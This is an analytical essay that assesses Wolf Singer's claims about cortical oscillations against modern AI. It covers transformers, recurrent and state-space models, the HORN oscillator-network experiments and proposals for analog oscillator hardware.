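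The resemblance has limits. Unlike neurons in an assembly, tokens within a layer don't influence one another back and forth until they settle. Parts of a transformer also fit Singer's description well. Its output layer has one unit for each token in the vocabulary, which is a labeled line in the strictest sense, and the feedforward units between attention layers respond to learned combinations of features.

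Singer and Effenberger also say that such networks cannot use time for computation. A single pass through a transformer indeed has no dynamics. But to write a text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, appends it and runs again on the longer text, so the whole system forms a loop. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 successive layer operations, which helps explain why models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps.

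This loop is much narrower than those in the cortex. Although the model can reuse keys and values stored for earlier tokens, only the chosen token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Nothing in this loop corresponds to the phase of an oscillation or the timing of a spike. Singer's 2026 statement that AI has to simulate the temporal dimension, while in brains it emerges from the dynamics, is therefore more accurate than the claim that AI is not dynamic.

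### Backpropagation and AlphaGo

Two of Singer's technical statements from 2021 were wrong when they appeared. One was that backpropagation cannot train recurrent networks because it is insensitive to relations in time. Engineers had been training recurrent networks with backpropagation for decades, by unrolling the network into one copy per time step and sending the errors backwards through the copies. A year before Singer's chapter, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte described this method, backpropagation through time, as the most widely used.

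The method often works badly over long periods. At each step backwards, the error signal is multiplied by a factor that depends on the connections. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of the signal is left after 100 steps, and if it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces this problem by using units that can hold a value almost unchanged for many steps. Singer and Effenberger now describe such training as challenging rather than impossible, and they used backpropagation through time to train their own networks.

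Singer's objection that backpropagation is biologically implausible still holds, because the method has to store the network's past activity and work through it in reverse. But the objection is about how brains learn, and in 2019 Singer thought the difference in learning methods "not crucial" because the results of training are similar.

Singer also mistakenly gave AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as an example of a system that uses LSTM. The papers cited for this, by David Silver and colleagues from 2017 and 2018, describe a feedforward network with residual connections and no LSTM. The network receives the recent past as a stack of eight board positions, which in effect turns time into space. A separate search procedure runs the network repeatedly on possible future positions, so the system loops, but not through recurrent connections. DeepMind did use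 an LSTM in AlphaStar, its 2019 system for the video game StarCraft II.

### What digital computers find difficult

Singer and Effenberger write that binding features, segmenting scenes and parsing speech are "notoriously difficult" for conventional digital computers, because these tasks require analyzing a vast number of nested relations almost simultaneously. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute's *Researchers discover novel computational principle based on oscillatory brain dynamics* (2025) describes the ability to solve such tasks as necessary for understanding visual scenes and language.

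This no longer describes AI in late 2026. Language models running on digital chips converse, translate and write software, and voice assistants follow ordinary speech. In November 2025, Meta released SAM 3, which finds and outlines every object in an image that fits a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and can track the objects through a video. Meta reported that SAM 3 processes an image with more than 100 such objects in about 30 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor, roughly a tenth of the time between two shifts of gaze. These systems still make mistakes and use far more power than a brain.

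The public versions of Singer's argument go further. DAI Heidelberg's *Wolf Singer and Hannah Monyer*, which advertises a public conversation between the two neuroscientists, quotes Singer as saying, "A housefly outshines any robot!" That is defensible as a remark about how much a fly does with a tiny brain. The organizers also write that AI cannot develop new ideas because it lacks essential features of natural networks. That claim is much harder to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

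### Does AI need to work like the cortex?

Singer claims that the cortex works differently from current AI and that AI needs what makes the cortex different. These claims need separate evidence, and the evidence for the first is strong. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider recurrent computation in the primate brain beyond doubt, partly because researchers can disrupt perception by interfering with a visual area just as signals return to it. Biological neurons are also far more complex than artificial units. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, a deep network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the behavior of one biological neuron.

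None of this shows that AI has to copy these features. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) notes in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* that many advances in modern AI have no clear parallel in biology. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI is discovering "new routes to intelligence". Srikanth Ramaswamy, another neuroscientist interviewed there, partly disagrees. He thinks biological detail could greatly improve AI's reasoning, and his team found in preliminary work that artificial units learned better when they fired at different rates.

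An older forecast gives some idea of how the second claim has fared. In *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience* (2021), Monaco, Rajan and Hwang argued that larger models, more data and more computing power were unlikely to give AI abilities such as abstraction and flexible problem-solving, and that synchrony and nested oscillations might help. Scaled-up transformers have since gained these abilities to a large degree without oscillations. The forecast has held up better on energy use and on learning from few examples.

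Recurrence itself has meanwhile returned to AI. State-space models keep a running summary of their input, which in the simplest case follows the rule hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ. Starting from zero, three steps give

h₃ = a²b·x₁ + ab·x₂ + b·x₃

With a = 0.9, an input's contribution shrinks to 12 percent after 20 further steps, which is a simple form of fading memory. Because the rule only multiplies and adds, a computer can calculate many steps in parallel during training, which removes much of the old disadvantage of recurrent networks.

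Mamba, introduced by Albert Gu and Tri Dao in 2023, adjusts a and b to the current input, so it retains some inputs longer than others. Its version with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable values of a network) matched transformers twice its size and generated text up to five times as fast. Its successor Mamba-3, from 2026, lets the summary rotate as well as fade. This helps it track, for example, whether its input has contained an odd or even number of ones, since each one can turn the summary half a circle. But a summary of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so many designers combine recurrent layers with attention. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in October 2025, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. It outperformed a comparable model that used only attention, and generated text up to six times as fast when working with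 a million tokens.

Other models apply recurrence to depth by passing the same material through the same layers several times. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers, but repeating the middle four 32 times gives it an effective depth of 132. More repetitions improved its results on reasoning tests, up to the amount of computation that a model with 50 billion parameters would normally use.

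The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, also from 2025, is modeled more directly on the brain, with a slow and a fast recurrent module. With only 27 million parameters, it solved 32 percent of a hidden set of visual puzzles in a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. But the foundation found that a transformer of similar size did nearly as well in its place, and that most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer. These results support Singer's view that loops are useful, but they don't yet show that the loops have to resemble the cortex's. All of these models also run on digital hardware and learn by backpropagation.

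### Machine consciousness and moral agency

Singer considers it premature to debate whether machines can be conscious or bear moral responsibility, because artificial and natural systems compute so differently and neuroscientists don't yet understand how brains produce cognitive functions. His main argument, however, is about culture, and it would apply even to a machine that computed exactly as the cortex does.

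The argument extends Singer's theory of perception to how people see themselves. When beings with human cognitive abilities interact, they create social realities, such as shared beliefs and values. These become priors through which people come to see themselves as having an immaterial side. Singer thinks that intentionality, responsibility, morality and some aspects of consciousness, including the felt quality of experience, belong to this side. In his account, they required two major transitions, first the biological evolution of cognition and then the cultural evolution of social realities. *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy* (Singer, 2025) returns to cultural evolution and the self-model.

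A machine with all the functions of an individual human brain would therefore still lack these qualities. Singer sees two ways machines might acquire them. People could raise the machines like children in human communities, with emotional bonds as well as instruction, or the machines could develop a society and culture of their own. By this standard, training a language model on human writing would not be enough, because it transmits explicit knowledge without a shared upbringing.

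Christoph von der Malsburg, who first proposed binding by synchrony, sets a similar condition for autonomy. In a September 2026 hpd interview, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), he argues that machines cannot develop real autonomy unless they are rooted in a physical and social environment.

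## The oscillator networks of 2025 and the proposal for analog hardware

Nobody can switch off the oscillations in a living cortex without changing other things, because the inhibition that helps produce them also sharpens contrast, suppresses noise and controls how strongly neurons respond. Singer and Effenberger acknowledge that most of the evidence for a function of oscillations is therefore correlational.

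To get around this, Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, simulated recurrent networks in which every unit, or node, is a damped harmonic oscillator. Like a weight on a spring, it swings back and forth after a push and gradually comes to rest. They call such a network a harmonic oscillator recurrent network (HORN). Ordinary recurrent networks can develop oscillations too, but training changes their connections and easily disrupts the rhythm. In a HORN the rhythm is built into the nodes, and the researchers can abolish it by changing one number. Each node usually represents a small circuit of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and earlier recordings from monkeys had shown that gamma activity in the visual cortex behaves much like a damped oscillator.

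### How a HORN works

Each node has a position x and a velocity y. At every time step, the network updates them as follows:

y(t+1) = y(t) + α·tanh(I_rec/√n + I_ext) − 2γ·y(t) − ω²·x(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + y(t+1)

I_ext is the weighted input from the stimulus, and I_rec is the weighted input from the network's n nodes, including the node itself. The function tanh limits the combined input to between −1 and 1, and α sets how strongly it drives the node. The term −ω²·x pulls the node back toward rest, so ω sets its natural frequency, while −2γ·y acts as friction. When the damping γ exceeds ω, the node returns to rest without oscillating.

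The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network received each image row by row, one pixel per step, over 784 steps. A vertical line crosses each row in the same column, so it produces a pulse every 28 steps. A node with ω = 2π/28, or about 0.224, completes one cycle in that time, and each pulse pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two vertical lines 14 columns apart produce a pulse every 14 steps, and every second pulse then pushes against the node's motion.

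Suppose that γ = 0.01, that each pulse adds a swing of size 1, and that tanh and the other nodes play no part. A swing then shrinks to about 75 percent of its size in 28 steps and about 87 percent in 14. A long series of pulses 28 steps apart builds up to

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … ≈ 4

while pulses 14 steps apart leave only

1 − 0.87 + 0.87² − … ≈ 0.5

The node therefore responds over seven times more strongly to one line than to two. A leaky integrator, a unit that adds up its input while the total slowly decays, would respond more to the two lines because they contain more pulses. Slightly slanted lines produce pulses 27 or 29 steps apart, which the oscillator also amplifies. Its frequency acts as a prior for long pen strokes. When Effenberger and colleagues searched over settings, they found that frequencies near 2π/28 and low damping worked best, and that accuracy dropped once damping stopped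 the nodes from oscillating.

### What the experiments found

The team compared HORNs with leaky integrators, a basic recurrent network, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They matched the networks by the number of adjustable values. At about 2,500 values, a HORN has 43 nodes, a GRU network 25 and an LSTM 22, because gated units need several sets of connections each. At about 10,000 values, the node counts are 94, 54 and 47. The team trained all the networks with backpropagation through time, from ten random starting points each.

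HORNs learned faster and were more accurate for their size, and their advantage was largest in the smallest networks. They also did better at recognizing spoken digits and predicting a chaotic time series, again mainly when the networks were small. The paper plots most of these accuracies as curves and gives few exact figures.

The gap widened when the researchers added random noise to every pixel, in some tests with a standard deviation as large as the whole brightness range. The HORNs' accuracy declined gradually, even when the test noise differed from the training noise. Their nodes respond weakly to rapid fluctuations, which filters out much of the pixel-to-pixel noise.

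In a harder version of the task, the same random permutation scrambled the pixels of every image, so strokes no longer produced regular pulses. Here, networks with varied natural frequencies learned faster than networks whose nodes all shared the best single frequency. On unscrambled digits, the two kinds were about equally accurate in the end, but the varied networks did not need a search for the right frequency. Random delays between nodes also improved results on scrambled digits, and longer maximum delays helped more.

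The team also built networks from two connected layers of 32 nodes. Many of these networks outperformed a single layer with a similar number of adjustable values, especially when the upper layer oscillated more slowly, as higher areas of the cortex do. One network whose layers shared a frequency band failed to learn.

Before training, the nodes of a uniform HORN oscillated almost in unison. As the network learned, this overall synchrony declined and more complex patterns emerged that differed between digits. The original binding hypothesis might not suggest this change, but a network whose nodes all do the same thing has few ways to represent different images.

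This may explain a surprising result about learning rules. Effenberger and colleagues found that backpropagation had changed the recurrent connections much as Hebbian learning would. They then adjusted those connections with simple correlation rules, while still training the input and readout with backpropagation. In uniform networks, an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections between nodes with correlated activity, did about as well as full backpropagation. In networks with varied frequencies, the ordinary Hebbian rule improved on fixed connections.

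In the text of their companion paper, Singer and Effenberger attribute the result in uniform networks to a Hebbian rule, but in the figure caption they attribute it to the anti-Hebbian one. The caption is consistent with the main paper and with the need to break up the initial synchrony. The distinction matters because Singer's account of learning in the cortex depends on strengthening correlated connections.

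### Is oscillation responsible?

The tasks are small by the standards of AI, and good performance on them does not always depend on the features that make a HORN resemble the cortex. In one experiment, 196 nodes each received a two-by-two-pixel patch of a digit. The digit appeared for a single step, and the network had 150 steps to process it. Training on intact digits produced strong links between neighbouring nodes, as in the visual cortex, and waves travelled across the network. Training on scrambled digits produced no such local structure, yet accuracy was 90.48 percent, compared with 90.21 percent on intact digits. The wiring came to reflect the regularities of the images, as Singer's theory predicts, but continuous contours gave the network no advantage. A linear classifier applied directly to the pixels reaches about 92 percent on MNIST.

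Leaky integrators sometimes did well too, once the researchers had tuned them. Effenberger and colleagues explain that leaky integrator and oscillator networks both add a small change to their previous state at each step, which keeps the error signal from vanishing during training. Part of the oscillator networks' advantage over other recurrent networks may therefore not come from oscillation.

Increasing the damping is a cleaner test because it leaves the connections unchanged, but it also shortens a node's memory. With γ = 0.01, a disturbance takes about 100 steps to fade to a third of its size, but it takes only a few steps when the damping is just high enough to stop oscillation. The drop in accuracy could therefore reflect the loss of memory as well as the loss of oscillation.

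Researchers partly based at Singer's institute have found that performance can improve while oscillation declines. In *Conductance-based reversal potentials in spiking recurrent neural networks enhance energy efficiency*, Rodrigues, Gasco-Galvez and Vinck (2026) trained networks of spiking units to recognize spoken digits in English and German. They made the units more realistic by letting the effect of each incoming spike depend on the receiving unit's voltage. In two-layer networks, accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.9 percent while the share of oscillating units fell from 87 to 42 percent. They conclude that a tendency to oscillate may not in itself help. They note that an oscillator has two linked variables, one fast and one slow, so the extra variable might account for the benefits that others attribute to rhythm. However, their change altered several properties of the units at once, so it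 doesn't isolate the effect of oscillation either.

Chandravadia and Imam (2026), in *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations*, provide better evidence that oscillators help when their frequencies suit the task. They fed raw recordings of spoken English digits to a network of 256 oscillators, which identified 89 percent of the digits. The network did best with natural frequencies of 1 to 5 cycles a second, the range in which the loudness of speech mainly rises and falls. Above 40 cycles a second, it did no better than guessing. Speeding up or slowing down the speech lowered accuracy by about 20 percent. For street noises, which lack the rhythm of speech, oscillators gave no real benefit.

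The non-oscillating network in this study scored 5 percent on the English digits, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. It had failed to learn at all, so the size of the gap between it and the oscillating network means little. It did well when Chandravadia and Imam replaced the raw recording with a standard measure of the recording's changing loudness. The oscillators thus seem to have extracted information that a simple preprocessing step can also provide. Building in the rhythm speeds up learning but isn't always necessary, since a network whose nodes had no natural frequency eventually learned to oscillate at the right rate.

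### Does a HORN bind features?

In the Ernst Strüngmann Institute's announcement, Singer said that the work confirms that synchronized oscillations can bind the features of an object. But none of the tasks in the main paper required a network to separate objects shown together. Each MNIST image contains one digit. In a memory test, the network received two stimuli in sequence, and a classifier identified both from the lingering activity. Some line drawings used to train priors could contain up to three segments, but the network had to distinguish orientations, not work out which parts belonged to which object. A HORN can therefore classify an object without having to resolve the superposition problem that synchrony was meant to solve.

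The simulations also depart from Singer's view in 2021 that oscillation probably carried no information by itself. Oscillations do carry information in a HORN, because its readout uses the positions of the nodes, which depend on the size and phase of their swings. The two views can be reconciled if the waves of a population of neurons arrange the spikes of its members. But Effenberger and colleagues acknowledge that their nodes don't capture spikes, so one can't tell from the model whether this happens or whether millisecond synchrony matters.

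Other groups have tested grouping by oscillators more directly. Effenberger and colleagues cite Liboni and colleagues, who used travelling waves in a recurrent network to divide images into segments. In 2024, Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons, based on a standard model of synchronization. In that model, the phase θᵢ of each oscillator changes at the rate

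ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ·sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is its natural frequency and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection from oscillator j. If j is slightly ahead and the connection is positive, the sine term speeds i up, and if j is behind, it slows i down. Miyato and colleagues replaced the single phase with a direction in several dimensions and trained the connections. Their networks could pick out objects in images, including photographs, without labels to learn from. This is closer to von der Malsburg's original proposal than anything in the HORN experiments, although it shows that synchrony can group features in a machine, not that the cortex groups them this way.

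### Oscillators in larger models

State-space models bring oscillators closest to mainstream AI. At each step, these models multiply their running summary of the input by a factor that shrinks it. If the factor is a complex number, the multiplication also rotates the summary, which then behaves like a damped oscillator. An isolated HORN node without tanh works the same way, with its amplitude shrinking by a factor of √(1 − 2γ) at each step. *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (2026) establishes a more general correspondence between state-space models and an exactly solvable network of nonlinear oscillators.

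LinOSS, which Rusch and Rus introduced in 2024, uses oscillators explicitly. According to *Upper Approximation Bounds for Neural Oscillators* (2025), oscillator models from Rusch and Rus predicted heart rates from wrist sensors better than some other state-space models. LinOSS has no damping, which suits physical systems that conserve energy. *Oscillatory State-Space Models as Inductive Biases for Physics-Informed Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) reports that a network for solving physics equations did better with LinOSS than with Mamba or other components whose memory gradually decays, and attributes the gain to the absence of decay.

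Language has different requirements. *An Input-Dependent Readout Phase for Resonant Sequence Models* (2026) examines ResonatorLM, an oscillator language model that processes text one character at a time. Removing the damping destroyed information that a simple readout could otherwise use. At every level of damping, information about an ordinary character disappeared from the oscillators' state within a few steps. Letting the input determine which part of the state to read fixed the model's failure on texts longer than those in its training. ResonatorLM has 6 million parameters, compared with 3 billion in one version of Mamba, so its results don't yet show whether explicit oscillators would improve a large language model.

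The role of interference between oscillators is also uncertain. Yuan, Wiggins and Botteldooren (2025) considered earlier oscillator models too simple to capture the interactions in neural circuits, so in *BioOSS* they designed a state-space model in which activity spreads like a wave. But Powanwe (2026), in *Frequency-Based Reservoir Computing*, found that connections between oscillators could be optional. Powanwe built a reservoir of 301 units, each with its own frequency, and trained only the readout. This reservoir predicted two standard chaotic time series at least as well as a randomly connected one. Each unit amplified the parts of the input near its own frequency, and for every connected network Powanwe could find an unconnected one with similar properties. This is evidence against the idea that useful computation with oscillators always depends on their interaction, though predicting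 a time series doesn't require binding.

### Analog hardware

Singer and Effenberger expect that engineers can build HORNs as small analog circuits that work at room temperature and use little energy. Components such as memristors, whose electrical resistance depends on past current, could serve as Hebbian connections. Singer and Effenberger see such devices as a complement to digital computers. They disclosed in the main paper that they have applied for a European patent on hardware versions of the network. The companion paper makes the same hardware proposal but declares no competing interests.

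The argument for analog hardware is that it would use less energy, because a digital computer has to calculate every step and move the results to and from memory. To read one digit, a 94-node HORN needs 94² × 784, or nearly 7 million, multiplications for its recurrent connections alone. In an analog circuit, voltages can represent the oscillators' positions and velocities, and all of them change together as current flows.

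In *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025) built a four-node oscillator network on a programmable analog computer made by anabrid, the company where Ulmann works. Because of the machine's limits, they left out tanh and each node's feedback to itself. They trained a digital model first, then transferred its 16 input and connection strengths to the circuit. A digital computer handled the readout, which had another 50 adjustable values.

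The digital model correctly identified 59.24 percent of the 10,000 test digits. The circuit's voltages mostly followed the simulated swings, but with the same readout, the circuit gave the same answer as the digital model for only 28.39 percent of the digits. The analog computer was accurate to within about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was too coarse for the fine distinctions the digital readout relied on. Carvalho and colleagues then trained a new linear readout on the circuit's signals, which raised accuracy to 75.50 percent. The digital model reached 73.75 percent with a new readout of the same kind. The circuit had preserved the useful information, but the readout had to be retrained to account for the circuit's imprecision.

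The experiment does not show that the circuit saves energy. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as energy-efficient, but their main text contains no measurement of its power use. Each digit took 6 seconds, so the whole test set took almost 17 hours. They also simulated the network digitally for every digit beforehand, to find the input strength that would make best use of the voltage range. A practical device would have to work without this step, because the simulation does the same computation that the analog circuit is supposed to replace.

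Larger circuits would also need many more connections. If every oscillator influences every other, doubling the number of oscillators roughly quadruples the connections. *Overcoming quadratic hardware scaling for a fully connected digital oscillatory neural network* addresses this problem in digital circuits that restore corrupted patterns. Those circuits settle into a stable state that represents the answer, whereas a HORN uses the activity as it changes. Powanwe's result suggests another solution, since 301 separate units need only about 1,200 internal connections, compared with more than 361,000 if all their components were connected. *Self-Oscillatory Neuron-like Devices for Unconventional Computing Applications* still describes the energy efficiency of oscillator hardware as a potential advantage.

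Singer and Effenberger also compare HORNs with quantum computers, because both use overlapping waves to represent many relations at once. They note that HORNs cannot reproduce entanglement, a quantum link between the parts of a system that makes it impossible to describe each part separately. A complete description of 100 HORN nodes takes 200 numbers, a position and a velocity for each node, while a description of 100 entangled quantum bits generally takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A laptop can therefore simulate the HORN easily, but no digital computer could store the general quantum state. Analog HORNs might save time and energy, but the analogy gives no reason to expect the exponential speedups that quantum computers offer for certain problems.
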